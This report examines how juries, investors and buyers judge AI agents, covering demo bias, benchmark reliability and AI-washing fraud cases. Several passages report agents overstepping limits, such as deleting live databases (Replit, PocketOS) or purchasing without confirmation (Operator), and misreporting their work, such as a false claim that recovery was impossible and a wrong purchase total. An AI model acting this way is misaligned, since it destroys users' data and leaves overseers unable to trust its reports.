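# How pitch juries, investors and procurement reviews assess the reliability and safety of AI agents

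## AI agents and the people who decide whether to use them

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that takes actions through tools, such as sending a payment, changing a customer's record, ordering groceries or editing a program's code. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a chatbot produces text, a person decides what to do with it. An agent works towards a goal over several steps, and at each step the software around the model turns the model's output into an action and returns the result to the model.

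Companies sell AI agents for customer service, bookkeeping, programming and many other kinds of office work. Before an agent starts work, the seller has to persuade a startup competition jury, an investor, or a company or public body considering buying it that the agent works and will not do harm. None of them can tell how dependable an agent is by looking at it, so they rely on evidence, most of which the seller supplies.

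Researchers do not agree on what separates an agent from a chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 30 widely used products, required four properties. The system had to work with little supervision and pursue a broadly stated goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls in a row on its own. It also had to be able to change things in its surroundings as well as talk about them, and to cope with loose instructions and unfamiliar tasks. An agent that a startup sells for one office job may lack the last property, but the other three are enough for its mistakes to cause serious harm.

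An AI agent's mistake can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's often does harm only when a person acts on what it wrote, as Staufer and colleagues point out. Aaraj (2026), in a commentary on agents in business in *Technology Innovation Institute*, makes the same contrast from the company's perspective: someone usually catches a chatbot's wrong answer, but damage is harder to contain once an agent has moved money or altered a hospital record.

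A hypothetical company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month and wants an agent to pay them. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order, looks up the supplier's bank details and sends the payment. If a chatbot misreads a total, a clerk can notice before paying, whereas the agent sends the wrong amount itself. The company then depends on the supplier's goodwill to get the money back, and may never recover it if the bank details belong to a fraudster. The agent can also repeat the error on every similar invoice until somebody reconciles the accounts.

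### Model, agent and deployment

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. The harness is the software that determines what text the model receives, which tools it can use, and when to retry or stop. Because the model is only one part of the agent, its test results are not test results for the whole product, though listeners may treat them that way when sellers name the model. A deployment is one agent as one organisation has installed it, with a particular model version, tools, permissions and controls.

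The harness can matter more than the choice between leading models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected scores on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule). Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. One of the six, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% in a different harness, a gain about twice the spread between the six models. On a smaller programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. Their position paper limits its claim to long tasks and models of similar strength. Those conditions usually hold when a buyer compares products built on the current top models.

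*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 benchmarks to estimate how well a ranking would survive a change in the test conditions. Its coefficient is the variance that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked, divided by that variance plus the noise that can reorder them, so a value of 1 means a perfectly stable ranking. The coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, meaning model and harness together, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the figure for models by at most 0.097, because extra tasks cannot average out the fact that some models suit some harnesses better than others. A leaderboard that reliably ranks the tested systems on one kind of task can therefore still be a poor guide to which model a startup should have built on.

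Even a sound test result for an agent does not establish how a deployment will behave, because that also depends on the agent's access and the systems it connects to. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and caused a 30-hour outage. Computing covered the incident under the headline *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, traces the deletion to an access key that the agent had found on the user's machine. The key gave access to everything in the account, far more than the work required. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API, which the agent used, carried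 them out immediately.

Railway recovered the data and then extended the 48-hour delay to the interface, so the customer could now reverse the same command if the same agent and model sent it again. No test of Claude Opus 4.6 could have revealed how Railway handled deletions. Railway has an interest in presenting the matter as fixed, but according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder of PocketOS, the customer, also put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision.

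Responsibility for a deployment is split similarly. Staufer and colleagues describe the agents that businesses assemble on platforms such as HubSpot's as a joint product of platform and customer. The platform cannot foresee every setting where a customer will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. The invoice agent's seller may have tested it with tidy supplier records and a payment limit of €5,000. If the buyer's records contain duplicates and its finance team sets no limit, the seller tested a different deployment from the one the buyer will run.

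### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is whether an agent can do a task. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds, how well it copes with changed conditions, and how predictable and limited its failures are. For these decisions, safety is whether the agent stays within its permitted actions and how much harm its failures cause.

Suppose two sellers offer invoice agents, and each agent pays 970 of 1,000 invoices correctly. The first always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, so the company can send those 30 to a clerk. The second fails on 30 invoices that have nothing in common, so a clerk would have to check all 1,000 to catch them, which is the work the company hoped to eliminate. Both agents are 97% accurate, but that figure doesn't show whether the failures are predictable or how much harm they do. An agent that sets 50 difficult invoices aside for a person does less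 harm than one that sends five payments to the wrong account.

Newer AI models are much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable overall, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, running each task five times and scoring the results on twelve metrics. Safety results were better, as the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks less often and severe violations were rare. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, which is close to the invoice agent's work. The study used a single harness for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge violations, so its exact figures may not carry over to other agents.

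Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average would give a high score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They also make the standard depend on the agent's role. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a person who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works alone. At that rate, an agent that processes 1,000 invoices a month would fail on 100 of them.

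Their paper opens with several agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. Two of these are well documented.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles, according to SaaStr's later account. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's system enforced it beyond the text given to the model. The platform also used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, and Lemkin restored the data himself.

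Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and announced separate databases for development and live use. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. Masad's remedy put the live data out of the agent's reach, so it did not depend on a model that follows instructions more reliably.

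The other case involved less money but is in some ways more instructive, because the seller had published figures beforehand. Operator was an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In his account, which the NZ Herald republished, he logged in to grocery services for it, walked away from the computer, and learned from a phone alert that it had bought eggs. The eggs, fees and tip came to $31.43, a sum also recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, but Operator reported a total of $19.68. Operator was supposed to ask before any purchase, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards. Fowler had not given it a card number, but his logins gave it access to his saved cards.

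OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document from the month before, makes the purchase look less like a freak event. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before risky actions. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation, on average, and went ahead without asking in the other 8%. That may be tolerable for someone buying groceries, but if the invoice agent had to ask before every payment and did so at the same rate, it would make about 80 payments a month without approval.

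In both cases the agent's report of what it had done was also wrong. A log kept by the database or the bank is better evidence than an agent's summary of its work.

### The jury, the investor and the buyer

A pitch jury at a startup competition, or at the closing event of a training programme for founders, decides which companies get a prize, a place or some publicity. It typically has a few minutes for each company. If it picks an agent that does not work, the jurors lose some credibility and the organiser loses some prize money, but neither has to give the agent access to their own accounts. The seller knows how many times the demonstration failed in rehearsal, and whether the task on stage is typical or was chosen because the agent can do it.

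An investor takes days to weeks to decide whether to buy a share of the company and at what price. Investors can normally lose only the money they put in, while a success may return it many times over. They can therefore sensibly back an unreliable agent, betting that the company will improve it, so their investment does not show that the agent is ready for use. The founders know things that a growth chart leaves out, such as how many early customers have stopped using the agent and how much of its work the company's staff quietly correct by hand.

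The buyer takes weeks to months to decide, and the amount it could lose has little to do with the product's price. An invoice agent might cost a few thousand euros a month and send out more than that in one mistaken payment. The harm can also reach third parties, such as the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS. The buyer would most like to see the seller's record of failures at other customers, with a note of what changed in the latest version. The buyer knows the state of its own supplier records, which the seller has usually never seen.

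Public information does little to close the gap. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents they studied had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Information was missing most often for business agents. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. An empty entry could mean that the company never ran the test or that it didn't publish the result, and some sellers may share results privately with serious buyers. The index covers prominent general-purpose products and leaves out specialised ones like the invoice agent, so it provides little direct evidence about the young companies that pitch to juries.

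### Kinds of evidence

The evidence that sellers offer varies in who picked the cases and how many there were.

| Evidence | What the decider sees | Who chooses the cases | How many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement in a pitch or brochure | The seller, if there are any cases behind it | Usually not stated |
| Demonstration | The agent doing a task, live or on video | The seller | One or a handful |
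| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of tasks that the agent completed | The benchmark's makers; the seller picks which benchmark to report | 33 to 307 tasks in nine of the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed |
| Pilot | The agent on a limited amount of the buyer's own work | The buyer, sometimes together with the seller | As many as the trial brings in: up to 1,000 in a month for the invoice agent |
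| Certificate | A third party's statement that the agent or company met a standard | The certifier, or whoever wrote the standard | Often not stated |
| Operating record | Logs of the agent in regular use | Nobody, since the work comes as it comes; the seller may still pick which customer's logs to show | Every run: 12,000 a year for the invoice agent |

The fewer cases a test includes, the more likely it is to miss a rare failure. Suppose the invoice agent pays the wrong account at random once in 500 invoices, or about twice a month. A demonstration with three invoices has a 0.6% chance of showing the fault, a test with 50 has just under a 10% chance, and a pilot covering a full month's 1,000 invoices has about an 86% chance. These odds hold only if the cases resemble the real work. If the seller has picked three clean invoices from familiar suppliers, the demonstration may have no chance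 of showing the fault.

A startup that has not yet sold its agent has no operating record and often no pilot, so a jury at that stage has to judge the agent by what the founders say and choose to show.

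## What a demonstration shows and what it hides

Founders who demonstrate an agent to a jury have usually chosen the task, the environment and, if they show a video, which run to include. Demo bias is the error of treating such a demonstration as a sample of the agent's ordinary work. A juror can make this error even when the founders are honest, because anyone with four minutes on stage will pick a task that fits the time and went well in rehearsal.

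### How sellers shape a demonstration

A seller gains most from choosing the task when the agent's failures follow a pattern. An invoice agent that always fails on foreign currencies may pay every domestic invoice correctly, so its seller can give a flawless demonstration by using only domestic invoices. Choosing easy-looking invoices helps the seller much less if the failures are random.

The setting of a demonstration can matter as much as the task. On stage, the invoice agent will probably work with a short, clean supplier list and a test bank account, since nobody wants to send real money in front of an audience. This is sensible, but it removes the duplicate records, expired logins and half-finished orders that cause trouble in a real finance department. An extreme example from outside AI is the truck maker Nikola, which appears in *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of technology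 fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Nikola's promotional video appeared to show a prototype driving down a road, but the truck was rolling downhill, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments.

A seller who records the demonstration can also choose which run to show. Suppose an agent completes a task only one time in five. If the seller films ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed, and the seller can show only that one. (Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k runs pass@k.) Editing can also make the agent look faster and more independent than it is, by removing a six-minute wait, two retries, or the moment when an engineer reworded the instruction.

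Hidden help misleads an audience more than a lucky run or an easy task does. Those still show the agent doing something, but if a person off stage completes the work, the audience learns nothing about the agent, however closely it watches. The help can also come from another machine. The SEC alleged that the blood-testing company Theranos ran most samples on modified commercial equipment while telling investors about its own analyser.

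### What a success proves

An honest demonstration shows that the agent can succeed at least once on that task in that setting. This matters when people doubt that any software can do the job. When several competitors can do it too, the jury needs to know how often the agent fails, and a few successes can rule out only very high failure rates.

If an agent fails at rate p and its runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After one success the limit is 95%, because an agent that fails 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding on a single run.

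| Successes in a row, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,497 | 0.2% |

The last row corresponds to an invoice agent that pays the wrong account once in 500 invoices. A buyer with 1,000 invoices a month would need about a month and a half without this error to rule out a fault that rare.

The limit is the highest failure rate that the evidence doesn't rule out. An agent with five successes may well fail far less than 45% of the time, but five successes don't establish that. The formula also assumes that the seller shows every run and that the tasks resemble the real work. If the seller picked five successes from an unknown number of attempts, those successes put no useful limit on the failure rate. Five runs on the same clean invoice show little about how the agent handles other work.

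Juries mostly have to tell good agents from poor ones, which is easier than measuring a failure rate. They can use the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a given result from a good agent divided by the chance of the same result from a poor one. If a good agent succeeds on 95% of runs and a poor one on 60%, a single live success favours the good agent by 1.58 to 1 (0.95/0.60). A juror who initially thought the agent was equally likely to be good or poor should now put the chance that it is good at 61%.

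Now suppose the seller ran the task three times in private and shows the best run. A good agent succeeds at least once in three runs with probability 1 − 0.05³, or 99.99%, and the poor agent with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. The ratio falls to 1.07, so the juror's confidence that the agent is good should rise only from 50% to 52%. A juror who doesn't know about the other two runs will still move to 61%.

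| What the jury sees | Chance with the good agent | Chance with the poor agent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One live success | 95% | 60% | 1.58 |
| One success, the best of three runs | 99.99% | 93.6% | 1.07 |
| Five live successes out of five | 77% | 7.8% | about 10 |
| At least nine live successes out of ten | 91% | 4.6% | about 20 |
| One live failure | 5% | 40% | 0.125 |

A live failure counts 8 to 1 against the agent, so it is far more informative than a live success. This gives sellers good reason to rehearse demonstrations or record them in advance. If hidden staff complete every task, a reliable agent and an unreliable one both succeed every time, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the jury learns nothing about the agent's reliability.

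Demonstrations are least informative about rare, severe failures. If one agent sends one payment in 500 to the wrong account and another sends one in 50,000, the safer agent is only about 1.002 times as likely to make a correct payment on stage.

### Nate and the investor who asked the right question

Nate was a New York startup with a shopping app that, as its founder, Albert Saniger, described it, worked much like an AI agent. He said a customer who found a pair of shoes on any shop's website could buy them with one tap, and AI would select the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Saniger with defrauding investors. He has pleaded not guilty, and the conduct described below is alleged.

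The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what investors saw. Saniger began raising money in the spring of 2019. He gave one venture fund a pitch deck that described Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention", and told another that the app processed orders in only 10 seconds on average. He also arranged for an employee of the first fund to buy something through the app, and the purchase appeared to work.

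The same employee asked Saniger how often the app currently failed, counting every order in which a person had to step in. On about 28 February 2020, Saniger replied that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% for Nate's target audiences and the sites where they were most concentrated. Each fund invested $4 million within the next five weeks. The SEC alleges that people, many of them contract workers in the Philippines, were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time.

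In June 2021, Nate closed a funding round that raised about $34 million more, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own stock. The same month, an employee confirmed to him in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

Several arrangements allegedly kept this from investors. Engineers stood by during product demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through. Saniger also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those investors placed later. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York adds in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees to keep the rate secret, in part on the grounds that it was a trade secret. The office also says that the Philippine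 call centre had hundreds of contractors.

In the autumn of 2021 Nate began to complete some orders with bots, programs that work only on the websites someone has trained them on. Nate's first pitch deck had criticised bots for crashing whenever a shop adds a product. In June 2022 the news site The Information cast doubt on the company's use of AI. According to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly still told investors that people handled only payment risk, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases". Nate failed to raise its next round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

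Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He also faces the SEC's civil suit. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described both cases as in their early stages, and the allegations had not been tested at trial. Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond, pretrial motions were due in September, and the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026.

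If the allegations are true, the fund's employee sensibly asked about the failure rate and made a test purchase, but neither check worked. Saniger's answer about the failure rate included no number of orders or time period. It covered the "automation piece only", left out problems such as failed cards, and assumed a user base that represented the whole world, so it sounds more like a projection than a measurement. The test purchase came from someone the company knew.

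An anonymous purchase would probably have gone through too, though perhaps more slowly, because workers were also handling ordinary customers' orders. Fifty anonymous orders placed in the same minute, and timed against the claimed 10 seconds, would have been much harder to fake. The employee could also have asked to see the dashboard.

### Where staging becomes fraud

The SEC made similar findings about Presto Automation, which was listed on Nasdaq until September 2024. The company's main AI product, Presto Voice, uses speech recognition to help take orders at drive-through restaurants (SEC, 2025). From September 2022 until at least May 2023, Presto claimed that the version built on its own technology eliminated the need for human order taking. The SEC found that workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of the orders placed through that version. The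 first version needed a person for every order, according to Cooley PubCo (2025), a law firm's blog.

According to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*, Presto said in August 2023 that its drive-thru system, Presto Voice, took more than 95% of orders without human intervention, but filings from that November showed that people helped with 70%. The system was in daily use at real restaurants, so the problem isn't limited to staged demonstrations. A restaurant owner could have watched hundreds of correct orders go through without learning how many the software had handled alone.

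Presto settled on the basis of negligence, without admitting or denying the findings, and paid no penalty, whereas Saniger could go to prison. In *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault, whose law firm represented Presto, see similar facts in both cases and attribute Saniger's harsher treatment to prosecutors' growing confidence with AI cases. AI washing is the usual term for false or exaggerated claims about what a product's AI does.

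Intent may explain the difference at least as well. Presto's reliance on people was well known inside the company, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *‘AI-Washing’*, while Saniger allegedly hid his company's reliance on people from most of his staff. The alleged VIP list would also be hard to explain as carelessness.

US securities law has no special rule about demonstrations, so the SEC has to identify a false statement, or an omission that makes another statement misleading, in connection with the sale of an investment. The statement must also be material. Nisli, a law student writing on AI washing in venture capital, explains that this means a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. One of the two provisions cited in the Saniger complaint requires knowledge or recklessness, while the other also covers negligence.

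By that test, showing an easy task or a tidy test account is probably ordinary salesmanship, as long as nobody presents it as typical. Showing the best of twenty recordings is harder to classify because, as Nisli notes, the boundary between marketing and misstatement is unclear when a founder overstates what a product can do without inventing capabilities. If the founder adds that the agent succeeds 95% of the time, that claim is specific enough to check.

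The SEC alleged that the advertising technology company Kubient made specific performance claims about its AI fraud detector without analysing any actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day. Secretly completing an investor's test purchase by hand is even harder to defend, because the investor takes the purchase as proof of automation and the seller knows it isn't.

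Few judges have had to draw these lines. Quinn Emanuel notes that the SEC's earlier AI-washing cases were settled without admissions and that Saniger's is the first headed for trial. These provisions apply to the sale of investments, so they have little bearing on staging in front of a pitch jury that awards only a trophy.

A pitch can also be false when the demonstration is genuine. Prosecutors accuse two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI-based business automation, of fabricating at least 90% of the company's reported revenue through sham customers. The alleged fraud did not concern the AI, as Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) notes, so testing the product would not have exposed it. The law firm nonetheless warns clients that claims about AI agents are a growing source of the same legal risk.

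### How much protection enforcement gives

A juror or investor can't assume that a regulator has checked the pitch. Nisli explains that companies raising money privately from wealthy or professional investors don't have to submit their pitch materials to the SEC for routine review, and a fraud may stay hidden if no investor or whistleblower comes forward. In Nate's case, journalists raised the alarm more than two years after the fund's employee made the test purchase. Charges came about five years after the purchase, when the company no longer existed.

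Penalties in the earliest AI-washing cases were small. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had marketed AI capabilities they did not have.

The SEC's total enforcement actions have since fallen, from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Those totals cover every kind of violation, and the agency's leaders reject them as a measure of success, so the decline doesn't show that the SEC has lost interest in AI.

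There is some evidence that it hasn't. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that the Reuters report identified no companies under examination. Large listed companies have more to fear from such a review than a startup that has just won a pitch competition.

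### How to get more out of a demonstration

Demonstrations are still worth having because they cost little, take minutes, and show a juror things that a benchmark score leaves out, such as how long the agent takes, whether it asks before it pays, and what it does when a record is missing. They are also hard to fake when the audience picks the task on the spot, because the seller can't know which run to rehearse. A person could still be secretly doing the agent's work, but one person can keep up with a single order far more easily than with fifty.

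Jurors should choose tasks the seller has not seen, within limits the seller wrote down beforehand. Without those limits, a juror might give a Hungarian invoice to an agent sold only for German ones and learn little from the failure. A juror can also include an invoice from a familiar supplier with a new bank account number, a possible sign of fraud. A safe agent would stop and ask. Few sellers would choose to show that on stage, but a buyer would learn more about safety from it than from another correct payment.

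Several runs don't have to take much longer than one, since many agents can each work on ten invoices in parallel. The jury should decide beforehand how many failures it will accept. If it requires ten successes out of ten, it will reject the agent with a 95% success rate 40% of the time. If it allows one failure, it will pass that agent 91% of the time and the agent with a 60% success rate less than 5% of the time.

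A jury that penalizes every visible mistake also gives sellers a reason to show a recorded video instead of a live demonstration. If the venue's internet connection is too poor for a live run, the jurors can send their tasks in the morning and ask for an uncut recording of every attempt.

Jurors should also see the logs, preferably those of the systems the agent acted on, because the seller could edit its own logs more easily than a bank's record of the payments. An agent's own summary isn't enough, as Operator's wrong total for the eggs showed. Timestamps can reveal long waits and retries, and a record of which account took each step may reveal that a person did some of the work.

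Finally, reviewers should establish what people do behind the agent. Many honest products rely on staff for difficult cases, and an invoice agent that passes 5% of its work to a clerk may be safer as a result. The seller should state what share of runs involves a person, who employs that person, and what information they can see.

An investor needs those answers because the value of the business depends on whether labour costs grow with every order. A buyer needs them because strangers may be reading its suppliers' bank details, and because it may not get the same staff after the trial. The answers should be in writing. Saniger's reply about 93% to 97% did not protect the fund that received it, but the SEC now quotes it in its case against him.

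## How pitch juries and investors judge startups

A jury usually scores each startup on a rubric, which lists the criteria and the points available for each. Organisers often publish the rubric in advance, so founders prepare accordingly. Many people who build agents also show them at hackathons, where teams write software in a day to a few weeks and juries use rubrics too.

### What the rubrics reward

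Startup contests mostly score the business. Washington State University's *Presentation Rubric*, for a business plan competition, has ten criteria worth up to five points each, from the team's skills to the funding it needs. Extreme Tech Challenge scores the team, the innovation, the fit between product and market, and the benefit to people and the planet. Neither has a separate score for a working product. By contrast, UC Irvine's *Final Product & Business Case/Presentation & Demos* (2025), a guide to two product contests, bases 40% of the score on the demonstration.

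Hackathon organisers care more about the software. AI Tinkerers, a network of local groups for people who build with AI, used five criteria for a New York hackathon on conversational agents in December 2025. Its *Judging Criteria for the One-Person Unicorn Hackathon* lists six criteria for an event in Paris, including how well the prototype works and how well the team tells its story. Startup Networks' *AWS AI Agent Global Hackathon* reproduces the judging weights for an agent contest run by Amazon's cloud business, and TECHNATION's *Challenge stages and deliverables* gives the weights for a 24-hour AI hackathon in Canada.

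A few hackathons score reliability or safety separately. They counted for 10% of the score in Microsoft's Agent Academy Hackathon, which ran from 12 May to 2 June 2026 according to Microsoft's *Meet the Agent Academy Hackathon Winners* (2026). AI Tinkerers' *Detailed Evaluation Criteria & Rubric*, for an event in Durango, Mexico, gives security and guardrails 25% of the score and says judges will ignore teams' business models. Ship It Right, a one-day software hackathon, gives testing and reliability 10 of 60 points, the same as the product and its demonstration.

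These ten rubrics are only a sample, so they show how much organisers differ but not how common each approach is. The table treats criteria as equally weighted where each carries the same number of points.

| Contest | Working product or demo | Presentation | Market or impact | Reliability or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State University | None | 10% | 30% for market, competition and sales strategy | None |
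| Extreme Tech Challenge | None | None | 25% for market fit, 25% for public benefit | None |
| UC Irvine | 40% | 10% | Part of a 20% score for the idea | One of six questions in the 10% presentation score |
| AI Tinkerers, New York | 20% | None | 20% | None |
| AI Tinkerers, Paris | 17% | 17% | 17% | None |
| AWS, from Startup Networks | 10% | 10% | 20% | None |
| TECHNATION | Part of a 30% technical score | 25%, including the demo | 25% | None |
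| Microsoft | No separate score | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| AI Tinkerers, Durango | Part of a 40% score | None | Part of the same 40% | 25% for security and guardrails |
| Ship It Right | 17%, including the presentation | Included in the demo score | None | 17% for testing and reliability, plus 17% for an automated code scan |

The New York and Ship It Right rubrics would treat the same flaw very differently. Suppose an invoice agent has a race condition, in which two copies of the agent sometimes pick up the same invoice at the same moment and both pay it. In New York, a prototype "must run end-to-end" and earns the full five points if it is fully functional, polished and ready to demonstrate. One correct payment on stage could be enough, and the judges would learn about the double payments only if one happened in front of them.

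At Ship It Right, judges receive automated scan results before the demonstrations, and the scan heavily penalises race conditions. The judges also score how well the software handles invalid data and simultaneous operations, and how thoroughly the team has tested its most important functions. The team's documentation must include an honest list of known issues, which is the closest any of the ten contests comes to requiring disclosure.

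Even so, this approach suits ordinary software better than agents. Every line of an agent's code can work correctly while the model picks the wrong supplier. Microsoft's judges look for "solid patterns" and the absence of obvious pitfalls, which they can check by inspecting the design. In Durango, judges look for defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. A team can earn those points without showing how often its defence works. None of the ten rubrics gives points for reporting how many times the team ran the agent and how many runs failed.

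Other contests come closer to testing an agent in use. Hawaii's state coding contest requires teams to deploy their application so that technical judges can run it themselves, so the team can't choose which run the judges see (HACC, 2025). Holistic AI devoted a track of an agent hackathon to performance and robustness. TinyFish's *Judging Rubric*, for a Singapore web agent hackathon, includes robustness under technical complexity and has a separate innovation score for "something that feels like it shouldn't be possible yet". An agent at the edge of what is possible will probably fail often, so the two scores may conflict.

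Organisers have a fair reason to leave out failure rates. A team that has spent 24 hours on an agent has no operating record, and penalising every flaw would deter the experiments the contest is meant to encourage. The omission matters more when a startup that already has customers uses the prize to persuade investors.

### Enthusiasm and funding

Most of the ten rubrics set aside 10% to 25% of the score for presentation, but a founder's manner can also influence the other scores. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, measured its influence on real funding decisions. They collected 1,139 videos that startups made between 2010 and 2019 to apply to five American accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. The median video lasted 68 seconds. Accelerators give young companies money and training, usually in return for a small share of the business. These accelerators offered every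 successful applicant in a given year the same sum, so Hu and Ma could simply compare startups that were accepted with those that were rejected.

Software scored the faces in ten frames per second for happiness and for negative emotions. It also scored the voices for excitement and positive tone, and the transcripts for positive, negative, warm and ability-related words. Hu and Ma then combined the scores into one number, the Pitch Factor, using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds what a set of measurements has in common. The Pitch Factor mostly measures how the founders sound, since its loadings are 0.91 for vocal excitement and 0.88 for positive tone, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.08 for happy faces. When people compared random pairs of videos, their choice of the more positive pitch matched the software's 89.5% of the time.

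The accelerators funded 8.5% of the startups. A pitch one standard deviation above average on the Pitch Factor was three percentage points more likely to win funding, an increase of about 35% over the average rate. Such a pitch is more positive than roughly five in six. The most positive fifth of pitches won funding 12.3% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the least positive fifth. Founders who used warmer language were more likely to be funded, while those who talked more about their ability were less likely.

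Two findings count against the explanation that better founders simply give better pitches. The association barely changed when Hu and Ma accounted for the founders' education, careers and startup experience. And among startups that had received early funding, those with more positive pitches later employed fewer people, raised less venture capital and were less likely to survive.

Hu and Ma's preferred explanation for this is that investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders. Suppose an investor rates each startup's quality out of 10, unknowingly adds as many as two points for enthusiastic delivery, and funds every startup that reaches 8. A founder with a flat delivery then needs a quality of 8, while the most enthusiastic founder needs only 6. The enthusiastic founders who get funded will have weaker companies on average, even if their enthusiasm does no harm.

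Investors may not notice that a positive pitch sways them. In an experiment, Hu and Ma asked 102 business students at Yale to watch ten pitch videos each, decide whether to invest, and estimate each startup's chance of success. The students earned course points according to how the real companies had fared. For each standard deviation increase in a pitch's positivity, the students raised their estimate of the startup's chance of survival by 2 percentage points, while actual survival was 11.7 points lower. Hu and Ma attribute about 82% of the bias to mistaken beliefs of this kind and 18% to a preference for positive people.

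The split could be different for professional investors, who have to work with the founders afterwards. If it is similar, though, telling jurors to ignore charm will not help much, because they sincerely believe the charming founder has the better company. A less positive delivery reduced the funding probability of all-women teams about nine times as much as that of all-men teams.

The study covers only recorded videos that founders had left public, not live pitches. Few of the companies were old enough to have been sold or listed on a stock exchange, so a handful of enthusiastic founders may yet produce the biggest successes.

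### What juries get right

Howell (2020), in *Reducing information frictions in venture capital*, studied 87 American startup competitions and found that the judges' rankings strongly predicted which companies would succeed. Winning itself also raised a startup's chance of outside finance by about 35%.

Howell compared startups just above the cutoff for winning a round with those just below it, to separate the effect of winning from the quality of the winners. The judges thought these startups almost equally good, so a large gap in their later funding probably comes from the win itself. About 24% of entrants went on to raise money, and the most cautious estimate in the 2018 working-paper version is that winning raised the chance of doing so by 8.5 percentage points. The win seems to work as a seal of approval, and prize money explains little of the effect, which was strongest among winners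 of final rounds who received no cash.

Almost all of the benefit went to internet and software companies. Howell's explanation is that investors can cheaply spread small bets over many such startups with "minimal due diligence", so they welcome a free signal. AI agents are software, and an investor who relies on a competition win in this way misses whatever the rubric left out.

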